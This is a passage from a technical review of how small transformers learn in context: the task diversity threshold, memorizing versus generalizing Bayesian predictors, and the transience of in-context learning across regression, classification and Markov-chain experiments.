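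They also leave open whether the method would work on large language models. The drift that Falck and colleagues found is a reason to doubt that it would. If a model's forecasts keep changing as it continues a list of coin flips, the share of ones depends partly on where the researcher stops, so it is unclear which estimate would count as the model's belief about the coin.

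## How the number of training tasks changes the predictor

With small transformers, unlike large language models, researchers can choose and count the training tasks. Aswadi and colleagues found that networks trained on four or eight tasks had a prior over only those tasks. But *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network trained on enough tasks stops behaving like this memorizing predictor, even though no other predictor has a lower expected training loss on a finite list of tasks.

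### Linear regression with a fixed list of tasks

In their experiment, a task is a vector w of eight coefficients. The team drew M vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one in each direction, and kept this list fixed. For each training sequence, they picked one vector from the list and generated up to 16 pairs of an input x and an output y = wᵀx + noise, with fresh inputs and a noise variance σ² of 0.25. They trained an eight-layer transformer to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs, using 128 million sequences in the standard runs.

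The team scored predictions by squared error. The best prediction is then the mean of the posterior predictive, so the comparison covers only these means. Both Bayesian predictors multiply the new input by an estimate of the coefficients. The memorizing predictor, dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), uses

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{l} e^{-E_l/2\sigma^2}},$$

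where Eᵢ is the total squared error that the listed vector wᵢ makes on the pairs in the prompt. The generalizing predictor, ridge regression, uses

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of X are the inputs in the prompt and y holds their outputs.

Suppose, for example, that there is a single coefficient and the list contains only two slopes, 0.5 and 2. The true slope is 1.2, every input is 1, and every output is exactly 1.2.

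| Examples | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 1.18 |

As with the half-red urn, the memorizing predictor starts well by luck and then settles on the nearest wrong answer.

A longer list of training tasks helps, but slowly. In eight dimensions, a typical task vector has length 2.8. Even with 16,384 tasks on the list, a new task of that length has only about an even chance of being within a distance of 1 of a listed task. Getting the same chance at half that distance would take roughly 256 times as many tasks, because the volume within a given distance of a task grows with the eighth power of that distance.

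### The task diversity threshold

With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the network's error closely followed that of dMMSE, and the network did very well on those tasks but badly on new ones. With more training tasks, it did much better than dMMSE on new tasks and somewhat worse on the training tasks.

This could be due to too little training. Each task appears in about 7,800 training sequences when there are 2¹⁴ tasks, but in only about 120 when there are 2²⁰. If that were the whole explanation, more data should push every network towards dMMSE. To test this, Raventós and colleagues raised the number of sequences per training step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024.

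The extra data moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression when the list had 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks, but closer to it, on both listed and new tasks, when the list had 2¹⁵ or more. The team calls this crossover, between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, the *task diversity threshold*. They infer that with unlimited data per task, the change from one predictor to the other would become abrupt.

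The result above the threshold is hard to explain from the training objective. The network trained only on listed tasks, and matching dMMSE would still have lowered its loss, but more training brought it closer to a predictor that doesn't use the list.

### Controls

The team repeated the experiment with other networks and data to find out what sets the threshold.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
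| Twice the training steps instead of twice the batch | Unchanged |
| Smaller network (four layers, half the width) | Between 2¹¹ and 2¹² |
| 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, with a larger network | Roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ |
| More weight decay, a penalty on large weights | Lower |
| More width or more layers in the smaller network | Higher |
| More width in the standard network | Unchanged |
| Coefficients from a Laplace distribution instead of a bell curve | Between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ |

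The effect of network size suggests that the ability to store the list matters, at least in small networks. Weight decay lowers the threshold but leaves the networks beyond it further from ridge regression.

The threshold roughly doubles when the number of coefficients doubles, while the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. With 2²⁰ tasks, the networks stayed about equally close to ridge for every number of coefficients tested, while dMMSE moved steadily further from ridge as the number of coefficients increased.

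A network might also do better on new tasks because it stores the listed ones imprecisely. To test this, the team built a smoothed dMMSE, which replaces each listed vector with a small bell curve centered on it, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed the smoothed dMMSE when trained on 2¹³ or more tasks. This rules out simple blurring as the explanation, but other kinds of imprecise memory remain possible. Because the smoothed prior keeps its curves centered on the listed vectors, it is always more spread out than the distribution that produced the tasks. A version that also moved the centers towards zero could come closer to ridge.

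In another test, the team built new tasks along a path between the vectors of two training tasks, rescaling them so that the vector in the middle was not unusually short. Tasks in the middle of the path are far from the training tasks. With 2⁵ training tasks, the network did as badly there as dMMSE. With 2¹⁰ it did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge.

Finally, they followed the smaller network through training. With up to 2¹⁰ tasks, its distance to ridge fell to a minimum and then rose. The number of steps to the minimum grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled it. This law broke down above 2¹⁰ tasks, where the distance was still falling after 2 million steps, well past the predicted minimum. The smaller network's threshold also stayed the same with eight times as much data. Both findings are evidence against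 undertraining, but the distance might still start to rise after much longer training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, also fell to zero by the end of these runs, and that alone slows any late change.

### Relative distance and the drift towards memorization

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that networks above the threshold only get closer to the generalizing predictor. They point out that Raventós's group drew this conclusion from the distance to ridge alone, and propose a *relative distance* that uses both predictors:

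$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(\text{net}, \text{gen}) - d(\text{net}, \text{mem})}{d(\text{gen}, \text{mem})}\right)$$

Here d measures how much two sets of predictions differ, for example by their mean squared difference. The result is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing one.

In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, performance on new tasks held up for all 100,000 training steps. The networks' absolute distances to both predictors shrank, but the distance to the memorizing predictor shrank faster, so the relative distance rose. Wurgaft and colleagues say this refutes the earlier claim.

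The two measures are compatible, and a little geometry shows why. Picture the two predictors as the ends of a straight line and the network as a point near it. If d is the mean squared difference, the relative distance is the network's position along the line. An error that takes the network sideways off the line adds equally to both distances and cancels. The distance to ridge includes that sideways error:

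$$d(\text{net}, \text{gen}) = d_{\text{rel}}^2 \; d(\text{gen}, \text{mem}) + \text{sideways error}$$

Suppose the two predictors are 1 apart. Early in training, a network has a relative distance of 0.1 and a sideways error of 0.5, so its distance to ridge is 0.51. Later, its relative distance is 0.3 and its sideways error is 0.05, so its distance to ridge is 0.14. The network's relative distance has moved towards memorization, even though the network is now much closer to ridge.

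On new tasks, the distance to ridge equals the network's excess error over the best possible predictor, so it is the right measure of how well the network handles them. The relative distance is better for detecting a slow drift that general improvement hides. If the drift continued, it would eventually harm performance on new tasks, because the sideways error cannot fall below zero. Wurgaft and colleagues think this harm would probably appear at every task diversity they examined, though it might take very long training.

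That prediction is an extrapolation and may not hold. In many of their runs with a constant learning rate, the relative distance appeared to level off before reaching 1. Their networks with 256 and 512 tasks may also have been below the threshold by Raventós's criterion, which is based on whether more data moves a network towards ridge or away from it. Raventós's smaller network had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. The two groups used different noise levels, prompt lengths and networks, so their thresholds are not directly comparable, but a drift at 512 tasks doesn't show that a network trained on 32,768 tasks would also drift.

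More recent work suggests that memorization has a real limit. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied networks trained on Markov chains. With more than about 256 chains, the networks memorized only some of them. A linear extrapolation suggests that they would memorize none beyond about 5,000 chains, and an estimate based on how memorization time grew was consistent with this. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) likewise found, in a simplified theory of training, that the error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls throughout when there are many. No finite run can show what a network would do with unlimited training, so this part of the dispute remains open.

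### Image classification and new function families

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) had already found such a transition outside regression, in image classification. They made many tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels of every image with a random linear map and shuffling the labels. Each task had its own map and shuffle, and the network had to classify an image after seeing other labeled images from the same task.

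As the number of tasks grew, the networks went through three phases. With few tasks, they classified images from listed tasks correctly from the start, and further examples made no difference. With more tasks, they improved over the course of a prompt, but only on listed tasks. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks, they also improved on new tasks, including ones made from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images they had never trained on. A memorizing predictor could produce the first two phases, since a single image may be enough to identify a task among a few but not among thousands.

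Near the transition, at about 6,000 tasks, the outcome depended on the random starting point. The team trained 32 networks for each number of tasks, and almost all ended up in one of two clusters, either memorizing or generalizing. An average over runs can therefore change gradually even when individual networks change abruptly. The abrupt change doesn't seem to occur everywhere, because the transition was much smoother for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST.

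This experiment has no exact Bayesian predictor to compare with, so success on new tasks could mean that the training tasks had become so numerous that even a perfect memorizer would do well. The regression experiment is more informative because it shows that the networks beat the best memorizer.

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) tested the Bayesian account with families of functions. If a prompt may come from any of several families, the posterior predictive weights each family's prediction by that family's posterior probability.

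In one test, the ten coefficients of a regression came from one of two families, each a normal distribution. The first coefficient was always 3 in one family and −3 in the other. The transformer's predictions matched the exact predictor's almost perfectly at every prompt length, and so did the coefficients the team inferred from them. A network therefore doesn't need separate steps to recognize the family and solve the task, since the weighted average does both. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similarly close match for mixtures of regression families.

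Panwar and colleagues also trained networks on sums of waves and found that the training data determined which functions the networks favored. When all frequencies were equally common in training, the networks showed no preference for slow or fast waves on short prompts. When either slow or fast waves were more common, the networks favored the more common kind, as a prior should.

The match broke down on families missing from the training data. Each family in this experiment used ten of the 55 possible products of two inputs, such as x₁x₂ or x₃², which allows about 29 billion families. The team trained networks on 10 to 5,000 of them. Networks trained on few families failed on new ones, while those trained on the most did equally well on new and familiar families and behaved much like a network trained on the full range. Performance on familiar families got worse as the number of training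 families grew, the same trade-off as in Raventós's experiment.

Panwar and colleagues also repeated the eight-coefficient regression with a larger network. On new tasks, the final network agreed with dMMSE when trained on up to 2⁶ tasks and with ridge when trained on 2¹² or more. In between, it matched neither, and the networks had first generalized and later partly lost that ability. The 2¹² result doesn't contradict Raventós's threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵, because Panwar and colleagues asked which predictor the network resembled at the end of training, while Raventós's group asked in which direction more data would move it.

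### A solvable model

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a transition mathematically. They studied *linear attention*, a simplified form of attention that leaves out its usual rescaling of the weights. After further simplification, the model's prediction for a new input x from ℓ examples is essentially

$$\hat y = x^\top \,\Gamma\, \Bigl(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i\Bigr),$$

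where Γ is a matrix that training has to find. The sum is a rough estimate of the task's coefficients, and Γ corrects it. The full model has one more term, which depends on the size of the outputs.

For d coefficients, Γ has about d² entries. The theory lets d grow without limit, along with the length of the prompt and the number of tasks k in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences in proportion to d². Lu and colleagues then compare the error on new tasks with the error on listed ones. The difference shows how far the model relies on the list. For long prompts and plenty of training data it approaches

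$$g = \begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa < 1\\[4pt] 0 & \kappa > 1\end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \kappa = k/d,$$

where ρ is the noise variance and c is a constant set by the ratio of training data to prompt length. The model therefore changes its behavior when there are as many tasks as coefficients. Without noise, the formula has a simple interpretation. If there are half as many tasks as coefficients, the listed vectors span only half the directions in the space. On average, half of a new task then lies in directions that training never covered, and g is 0.5.

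With shorter prompts or less data, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/κ once there are many tasks. For dMMSE, the number of tasks needed to bring the difference below a given level grows exponentially with d. Linear attention does better on new tasks because it cannot store a list of the training tasks. Its single matrix Γ can capture only their overall spread, which can be estimated from a moderate number of tasks.

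The theory explains why the number of tasks needed might grow in proportion to the number of coefficients, as it did in Raventós's experiment, but it doesn't explain the size of the threshold. For eight coefficients, the transition should come at eight tasks. Raventós's threshold was about 2,000 times higher, and the networks still matched dMMSE at 64 tasks. Full transformers have enough capacity to memorize a list of tasks, so something other than lack of storage must stop them.

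Lu and colleagues found a similar transition in small nonlinear transformers trained on tasks with 20, 40 and 80 coefficients. It occurred when there were slightly fewer tasks than coefficients. They trained these networks on a fixed set of sequences until the training error stopped falling, whereas language models mostly train on fresh text. Parts of the derivation are also heuristic, though simulations agree with the formulas. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the theory to training tasks whose coefficients vary more in some directions than in others. The transition remained, and its position didn't depend on which tasks the model was tested on.

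### What averaging over tasks can explain

Success on an unfamiliar task is not in itself evidence against a Bayesian predictor, because the posterior predictive averages over many functions and the average can be unlike any of them. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) argues that the exact posterior often predicts such successes.

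They trained transformers on noisy points from simple functions and compared the predictions with the exact posterior predictive in three cases:

- A network trained only on functions with a single upward step gave a smooth curve when the prompt's points lay on a rising line. Many different steps fitted the points about equally well, and their average is smooth.
- A network trained on waves of one frequency gave a nearly flat line when the prompt came from a wave of another frequency. No position of the familiar wave fitted well, and the possible positions canceled out.
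- A network trained on straight lines and level waves predicted a gently sloping wave, a combination that earlier work had suggested was out of reach.

In each case the exact posterior predictive had almost the same shape. Müller and colleagues also describe where this explanation fails, and they distinguish failures of the posterior from failures of the network.

The posterior may give little weight to training functions whose average would fit the data. In one test, the points went up and then down, and each training function had a single step, either up or down. An equal mix of one upward and one downward step would have fitted the points perfectly. But each of these functions alone fits part of the data badly, so the posterior gives both a low probability and predicts something much flatter. More data makes this worse. If the true function isn't in the prior, the posterior can also predict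 well at first and then concentrate on a wrong answer, as in the example with two slopes.

When the team moved the steps in the prompt further apart, making the data less likely under the prior, one network stopped following the posterior and predicted roughly the value of the nearest example, even though the posterior was still well defined. Another network's forecast for the next coin toss stayed the same however many heads the prompt contained. Its design takes weighted averages and ignores position, so one head and twenty heads produce the same output.

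With long prompts from a sloping wave, the posterior moved to a wrong function, but the network kept predicting a sloping wave. This departure from Bayes' rule improved the prediction, as in the regression experiment.

Averaging cannot explain Raventós's result, because dMMSE already averages optimally over all the training tasks and the networks still outperform it on new ones. The experiments in *Bayes' Power* could not have shown such a gap, because their training functions formed finely spaced grids that differed little from the wider range they came from.

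### Which prior "non-Bayesian" refers to

Raventós and colleagues call their networks non-Bayesian "with respect to the pretraining task distribution", and the label is correct in this sense. Above the threshold, the networks differ from dMMSE by more than smoothing or a shortage of data can easily explain.

Without that qualification, the label is misleading, since a network that matches ridge regression is Bayesian under the wider prior. The experiment with the Laplace distribution supports this reading. Ridge is not the best predictor for Laplace tasks, and the networks above the threshold approached the performance of a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. They had therefore learned the distribution the training tasks were drawn from, rather than defaulting to ridge.

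A single predictor could have a prior that covers both the list and the full distribution, but to match Raventós's networks, that prior would have to give the entire list well under 1% of the probability, even though every training sequence came from the list. If it gave half to each, the odds would be about 100 to 1 in favor of the list by the end of a prompt from a listed task, because fifteen examples provide about 22 bits of information about the coefficients on average, and it takes 15 bits to single out one of 32,768 tasks. The predictor would then behave almost like dMMSE, whereas the networks moved towards ridge on listed tasks as well.

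The prior that describes a network can be wider than even the full distribution its training tasks were drawn from. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained networks on regression tasks drawn from a cap around one pole of a sphere, then tested them on tasks near the opposite pole. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its pole, the networks also handled the tasks near the opposite pole, regardless of the number of coefficients. A Bayesian predictor with the cap as its prior gives those tasks a probability of zero.

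In each of these cases, one can find a prior that fits the network after the fact. But the stronger versions of the single-predictor account derive the prior from the training data, and Raventós's results with networks of different sizes are hard to reconcile with them. A list of 2¹³ tasks is above the smaller network's threshold but below that of the larger, standard network, so with the same list, more training data moves the smaller network closer to ridge regression and the larger one further from it.

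## Networks that generalize first and memorize later

A network's behavior on new tasks also depends on how long it has trained. In the regression experiments of the previous section, Raventós's and Panwar's groups both found networks that approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. Researchers call this gain and later loss of the ability to handle new tasks *transience*. Transience is harder for a single-predictor account to explain than the task diversity threshold, because one network shifts from one predictor to another while its training distribution stays fixed.

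### Copying labels or storing them

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) found early signs of transience in image classification. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contains eight drawings, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the network has to predict. Every character keeps the same label throughout training. In *bursty* sequences, the ninth drawing's character also appears three times among the first eight. A second character appears three times too, so the network can't succeed by repeating the most common label.

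There are two ways to solve a bursty sequence. The network can find the matching drawings in the prompt and copy their label, or it can store every character's label in its weights, which the team calls *in-weights learning*. Accuracy on the training sequences doesn't distinguish between them, so the team built two separate tests:

- The in-context test uses two characters that never appeared in training, with four drawings of each. The labels 0 and 1 are assigned at random in every sequence, so only the prompt can reveal which is which. Guessing gives 50%.
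- The in-weights test uses familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth drawing's character doesn't appear among the first eight. Copying is useless, and guessing gives about 1 in 1,600.

More bursty sequences and more characters both raised in-context accuracy and lowered in-weights accuracy. Network design also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size never got above chance on the in-context test.

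When some of the training sequences were not bursty, in-context accuracy could rise and then fall while in-weights accuracy grew. This is not very surprising, because the network can't copy a label when the prompt contains no matching drawing and has to store the labels to lower its loss.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ruled out this explanation by making every training sequence bursty, so that a model could solve the whole training task by copying from the prompt. Chan's group had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy peaks in this setting, but Singh's group continued for up to 50 million. In-context accuracy peaked and then declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly rose and the training loss kept falling.

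The training data covered only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁷ possible sequences, so repeated sequences can't explain the decline. But the individual drawings recurred many times, always with the same labels, which makes it possible to store them.

The team varied the network and the data to find out what affects the peak and the decline.

| Change | Peak in-context accuracy | Later decline |
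|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About equally steep |
| Wider network | Higher | Gentler |
| More drawings per character (from 10 to 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| More characters | Higher | Gentler |
| Moderately unequal character frequencies | Much later | Gentle |
| Very unequal character frequencies | No in-context learning | None to observe |

The last two rows use *Zipf distributions*, in which a character's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α. With an exponent α of 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the most common one, and the third most common appears a third as often. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern. Chan and colleagues had found that networks trained on such data for up to 500,000 steps had both abilities, because they stored the labels of common characters and used the prompt for the rest. Singh and colleagues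 found no in-context learning at all with an exponent of 2.

They suggest that large vocabularies and Zipf-like frequencies may explain why nobody had documented transience in large language models by 2023. As a small step towards language, they replaced the drawings with word vectors from the LLaMA models. In-context learning was weaker and in some runs never appeared, but whenever it appeared, it later faded.

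The choice of test also affects when the decline becomes visible. A stricter test swaps the labels of two familiar characters, so that the prompt and the stored labels give opposite answers. Singh and colleagues ran this test on a version of the task with preprocessed images. Networks trained on 1,600 characters never followed the prompt in more than half of cases. Networks trained on 12,800 characters did so for a while, then went back to the stored labels before the ordinary in-context test showed any decline.

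The most effective remedy was *L2 regularization*, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. With a suitable constant, in-context accuracy didn't decline within the training times tested, while in-weights accuracy stayed low or faded. With constants above 0.0001, in-context learning was transient again, and in-weights accuracy never rose above zero. Penalizing only the attention layers left in-context learning transient, while penalizing the image encoder or the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, reduced the decline.

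Networks still use the prompt at the end of such runs. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the final strategy is a hybrid, which they call "context-constrained in-weights learning". This makes sense for a network approaching the lowest possible loss, because the correct label always appears in the prompt of a bursty training sequence. The best predictor therefore uses both its stored labels and the fact that the answer must be one of the few labels present. Transience in this task means that the network loses the ability to learn a *new* label from the prompt, but still uses the prompt to narrow the options. The team also found a setup in which in-context learning appears and persists, so transience is common but not inevitable.

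### Four algorithms for Markov chains

Classification is a limited test of Bayesian accounts because accuracy scores show that the network's behavior changes, but not which predictor it matches at each stage. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used a task for which they could write down the candidate predictors. They drew a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 random Markov chains, most often with ten symbols each, and trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 symbols, each generated by one chain from the set. Chain n has a table Tₙ, whose entry Tₙ[i, j] is the probability that symbol j follows symbol i.

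They describe four algorithms. Two of them are *retrieval* algorithms, which weight each listed chain by how well it fits the prompt:

$$p(\text{next}=j \mid \text{prompt}) \;\propto\; \sum_n p_n\, L_n\, T_n[i,j]$$

Here i is the last symbol of the prompt, pₙ is how often training uses chain n, and Lₙ measures how well chain n fits the prompt. *Bigram retrieval* calculates Lₙ by multiplying chain n's table entries for each pair of adjacent symbols in the prompt. *Unigram retrieval* instead multiplies the long-run frequencies of the individual symbols under chain n.

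The other two are *inference* algorithms, which don't use the list. *Unigram inference* forecasts each symbol with its share of the prompt so far. *Bigram inference* applies Laplace's rule to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of i:

$$p(\text{next}=j \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{1 + \text{times } j \text{ followed } i}{\text{number of symbols} + \text{times anything followed } i}$$

Suppose there are two symbols, A and B, and two equally common chains. In one chain the symbol changes with probability 0.9 at each step, and in the other it stays the same with probability 0.9. The prompt is A, B, A, B, A.

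| Algorithm | Forecast of B | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | 0.50 | Both chains produce A and B equally often, so neither fits better |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.90 | Four changes in a row point clearly to the first chain |
| Unigram inference | 0.40 | Two of the five symbols are B |
| Bigram inference | 0.75 | B followed A both times, which gives (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) |

For this task, bigram retrieval is the memorizing predictor and bigram inference is the generalizing one. Park and colleagues note that both are Bayesian and differ only in their priors. The unigram algorithms are cruder because they ignore the order of the symbols.

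### A map of training time and task diversity

The team used two tests to find out which algorithm a network resembled. In the first, they shuffled the symbols in the prompt, which harms forecasts only if the network relies on pairs of adjacent symbols. In the second, they gave the network sequences from a new chain and checked whether its forecasts were closer to the listed chains than to an equal number of freshly drawn ones. If the network isn't retrieving listed chains, its forecasts should be about equally close to both sets.

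Plotted by training steps and number of chains, the combined results of these tests fall into four regions, one for each algorithm. Networks relied on single symbols early in training and on pairs later. With few chains, they stayed close to retrieval, and with many, they ended up close to inference. With intermediate numbers, they began near retrieval, changed to inference, and then slowly returned to retrieval.

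With 128 chains, for example, the error on both familiar and new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps. The error on new chains then began to rise, while the error on familiar chains kept falling. This pattern appeared mostly with between 32 and 1,024 chains.

Retrieval does badly on new chains partly because, with ten symbols, a new chain is usually further from its nearest neighbor on the list than from the average of the whole list. A longer prompt makes the forecast worse because it identifies that neighbor more clearly.

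The boundaries between the regions depend on the network and the data. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared. With a different positional encoding, unigram retrieval lasted much longer. With only two symbols, bigram inference hardly ever appeared, even with 2,048 chains. But each chain then has only two free probabilities, so a long list of chains covers the possibilities densely and the two bigram algorithms make almost the same forecasts.

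### Predicting the decline from familiar sequences

Networks near a boundary match none of the four algorithms exactly. Park and colleagues therefore described each checkpoint (a saved copy of the network during training) as a weighted average of all four:

$$p_{\text{network}} \approx \sum_{a} w_a\, p_a, \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

They chose the weights that minimized the squared error on sequences from familiar chains, and the fit was nearly perfect. With 64 chains, most of the weight moved from unigram inference to bigram inference, and after about 1,000 steps it began to move slowly to bigram retrieval. The loss on familiar chains fell smoothly during this time, with no visible sign that one algorithm was replacing another.

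A good fit is weak evidence on its own because the weights are adjustable. The stronger evidence is that the weighted average, with the same weights, correctly predicted both the sudden improvement and the later decline on new chains not used for the fit.

In checkpoints that had returned to bigram retrieval, the team found neurons whose outputs closely matched rows of the listed tables. They didn't find such neurons in the bigram inference phase, so the network seems to have stored the list later in training.

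The weights describe the change without explaining it. The team had to fit them again for every checkpoint and every number of chains, so the weights can't be used to predict what a network will do after another 10,000 steps.

### The same pattern in urns, regression and classification

Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether this sequence of predictors also occurs in tasks with less in common. Besides urns and linear regression, they used a simplified version of Chan's classification task. Each item is a point in space with a fixed label of 0 or 1, and the prompt lists noisy copies of several items with their labels. The network must label one more noisy copy of an item from the prompt. The memorizing predictor compares this copy with every item from training and ignores the prompt. The generalizing predictor compares it with the items in the prompt and weights each item's label by how close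 that item is to the copy.

For each type of task, they trained 11 networks, each on a different number of tasks, and mapped the relative distance from the previous section during training. They repeated this with different prompt lengths, numbers of dimensions and network widths, which gave 72 maps in total. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps.

The maps are broadly similar. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them without generalizing first. With an intermediate number, such as 256 urns, 64 regression tasks or 512 classification items, networks did well on new tasks at first and then got worse. With many tasks, they often still did well on new tasks at the end of the run. The rise and fall in performance on new tasks was least common in classification, where often only one or two of the tested item counts produced it clearly.

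The urn results rule out the possibility that transience is specific to the way *induction heads* form and decay. These attention circuits find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it. They help with both classification and Markov chains, and Singh's group had suggested them as a possible basis of in-context learning in their task. But the order of draws from an urn carries no information, and Wurgaft's one-layer urn networks showed transience without ever forming induction heads.

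The maps don't reliably describe the very start of training, because relative distance is based on the network lying roughly between the two predictors, and at first it doesn't. In regression, for example, the network may begin by giving the same average answer to every prompt. The evidence for "generalize first" therefore begins shortly after the start of training, once the network has moved past such crude predictions.

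### Three questions for a single predictor

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that any account of these results has to answer three questions:

1. Why does a network learn a predictor that fits its training data worse than the memorizing one?
2. Among all the predictors that fit worse, why does it learn the one that matches the source of the training tasks?
3. Why does it later lose this predictor?

The difference in fit can be large. In Park's task with 64 chains, a prompt of 400 symbols contains roughly 90 bits of information about the table of the chain that produced it. The generalizing predictor starts without this information, so its total loss is about 90 bits higher than if it had known the table. The memorizing predictor only has to identify one of 64 tables, which takes 6 bits. Bigram inference therefore loses about 0.2 bits more per symbol on familiar chains, yet the network still comes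 to resemble it. Too little capacity is not a good explanation in such cases, because the same network later memorizes the list.

Even if something prevents early memorization, a network could still learn many other imperfect predictors. It could memorize half the list, or store all of it imprecisely. The listed tasks provide some information about the wider distribution, since they are a sample from it and share its general features, but a network could use those features and still favor the listed tasks to some degree. Networks also pass through other imperfect predictors before they generalize, such as Park's unigram algorithms and the constant answer in regression. An explanation should therefore also cover why the network stops using these and then stays near the generalizing predictor for a while.

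The memorizing predictor's lower loss seems to explain the later switch, but not why the network generalizes first, since the loss function is the same throughout training. Something else must favor the generalizing predictor early in training and lose its influence later. In Singh's classification task, a small difference in loss was apparently enough, because the network switched even though copying already gave the right answer on the training sequences.

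A single-predictor account cannot answer these questions. It assigns one predictor to each training distribution, and its formula includes neither the number of training steps nor the difficulty of learning a predictor.

### Whether the optimality theorem is at fault

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the optimality theorem only describes the end of training, and that transience happens before that.

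This reply is correct but incomplete. Transience doesn't contradict the theorem, and the direction of the late change even supports it. In all three sets of experiments, networks moved towards a predictor that relies on the training list, as expected if they were approaching the minimum. In-context learning persisted in Singh's regularized networks, but this isn't a counterexample, because the penalty on large weights changes the quantity that training minimizes. So the theorem no longer determines which predictor is optimal.

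But the defense makes the account much less useful, because it applies only to networks that have trained for long enough, and nobody can tell from the training loss whether a network has. In Singh's and Park's experiments, the loss fell steadily while the network's behavior on new tasks first improved and then got worse. A researcher who tested Singh's network after 500,000 steps would have concluded that it was learning to use the prompt, but would have concluded the opposite after 50 million steps.

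Similarly, the main results of Xie's and Zhang's groups assume perfect pretraining, so applying them to a particular language model requires evidence that its predictions on the prompts of interest are close to those of a perfectly pretrained model. Zhang's bound for imperfect pretraining doesn't remove this requirement, because it doesn't imply that the remaining error will make the model resemble a different Bayesian predictor with a wider prior.

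### A prior that moves during training

Another way to keep the Bayesian account is to let the prior change during training, so that each checkpoint has its own Bayesian predictor. The prior would then cover all possible chains when Park's network uses bigram inference, and only the listed chains when it uses bigram retrieval.

This description works well for checkpoints that match one of the two predictors, but less well for the others. A change of prior alone can't explain the early unigram phases, because a network that predicts from symbol frequencies also treats the symbols as independent, which is a different likelihood.

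Checkpoints in the middle of the switch are even harder to explain with a single prior. Suppose a checkpoint's fitted weights are one half for bigram inference and one half for bigram retrieval. As with Raventós's networks, a single prior covering both the list and the full distribution would have to give the list very little probability. On a familiar chain, 400 symbols favor the list by odds of more than 10²⁰ to 1, so equal weights would require the list's prior probability to be below 10⁻²⁰. The predictor would then give the list almost no weight on prompts half as long and almost all the weight on prompts twice as long. Such a prior is possible, but nothing in the training data suggests it.

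The more basic objection is to the source of the prior, which both versions of the account take from how often each task or concept occurs in the training data. Park's networks received fresh sequences from the same list, in the same proportions, at step 600 and at step 100,000, so a prior fixed by the data can't have changed between those steps.

A defender can give up this link and infer the prior from the network's behavior instead, but the account can then fit any series of checkpoints without predicting any of them. To be testable again, it needs a rule for how the prior changes during training. The rule must predict when a network will switch from generalizing to memorizing, using only what a researcher knows before looking at the network's forecasts, such as the number of training tasks and steps.

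## A Bayesian model that weighs two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues propose a two-level Bayesian model that treats the memorizing and generalizing predictors as competing hypotheses about the training data. Each predictor applies Bayes' rule to the prompt. The model applies the rule again to assign each predictor a probability, which changes during training. The network's forecast is the average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by those probabilities.

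The approach comes from *rational analysis*, a method in cognitive science that explains behavior as the best response to a problem under realistic limits. The model's two assumed limits are that networks learn only a little from each training step and that they prefer simpler solutions, a tendency called *simplicity bias*.

### Evidence from training

Write M for the memorizing predictor, G for the generalizing one and S for the training sequences. Bayes' rule gives the log odds of M over G, called η:

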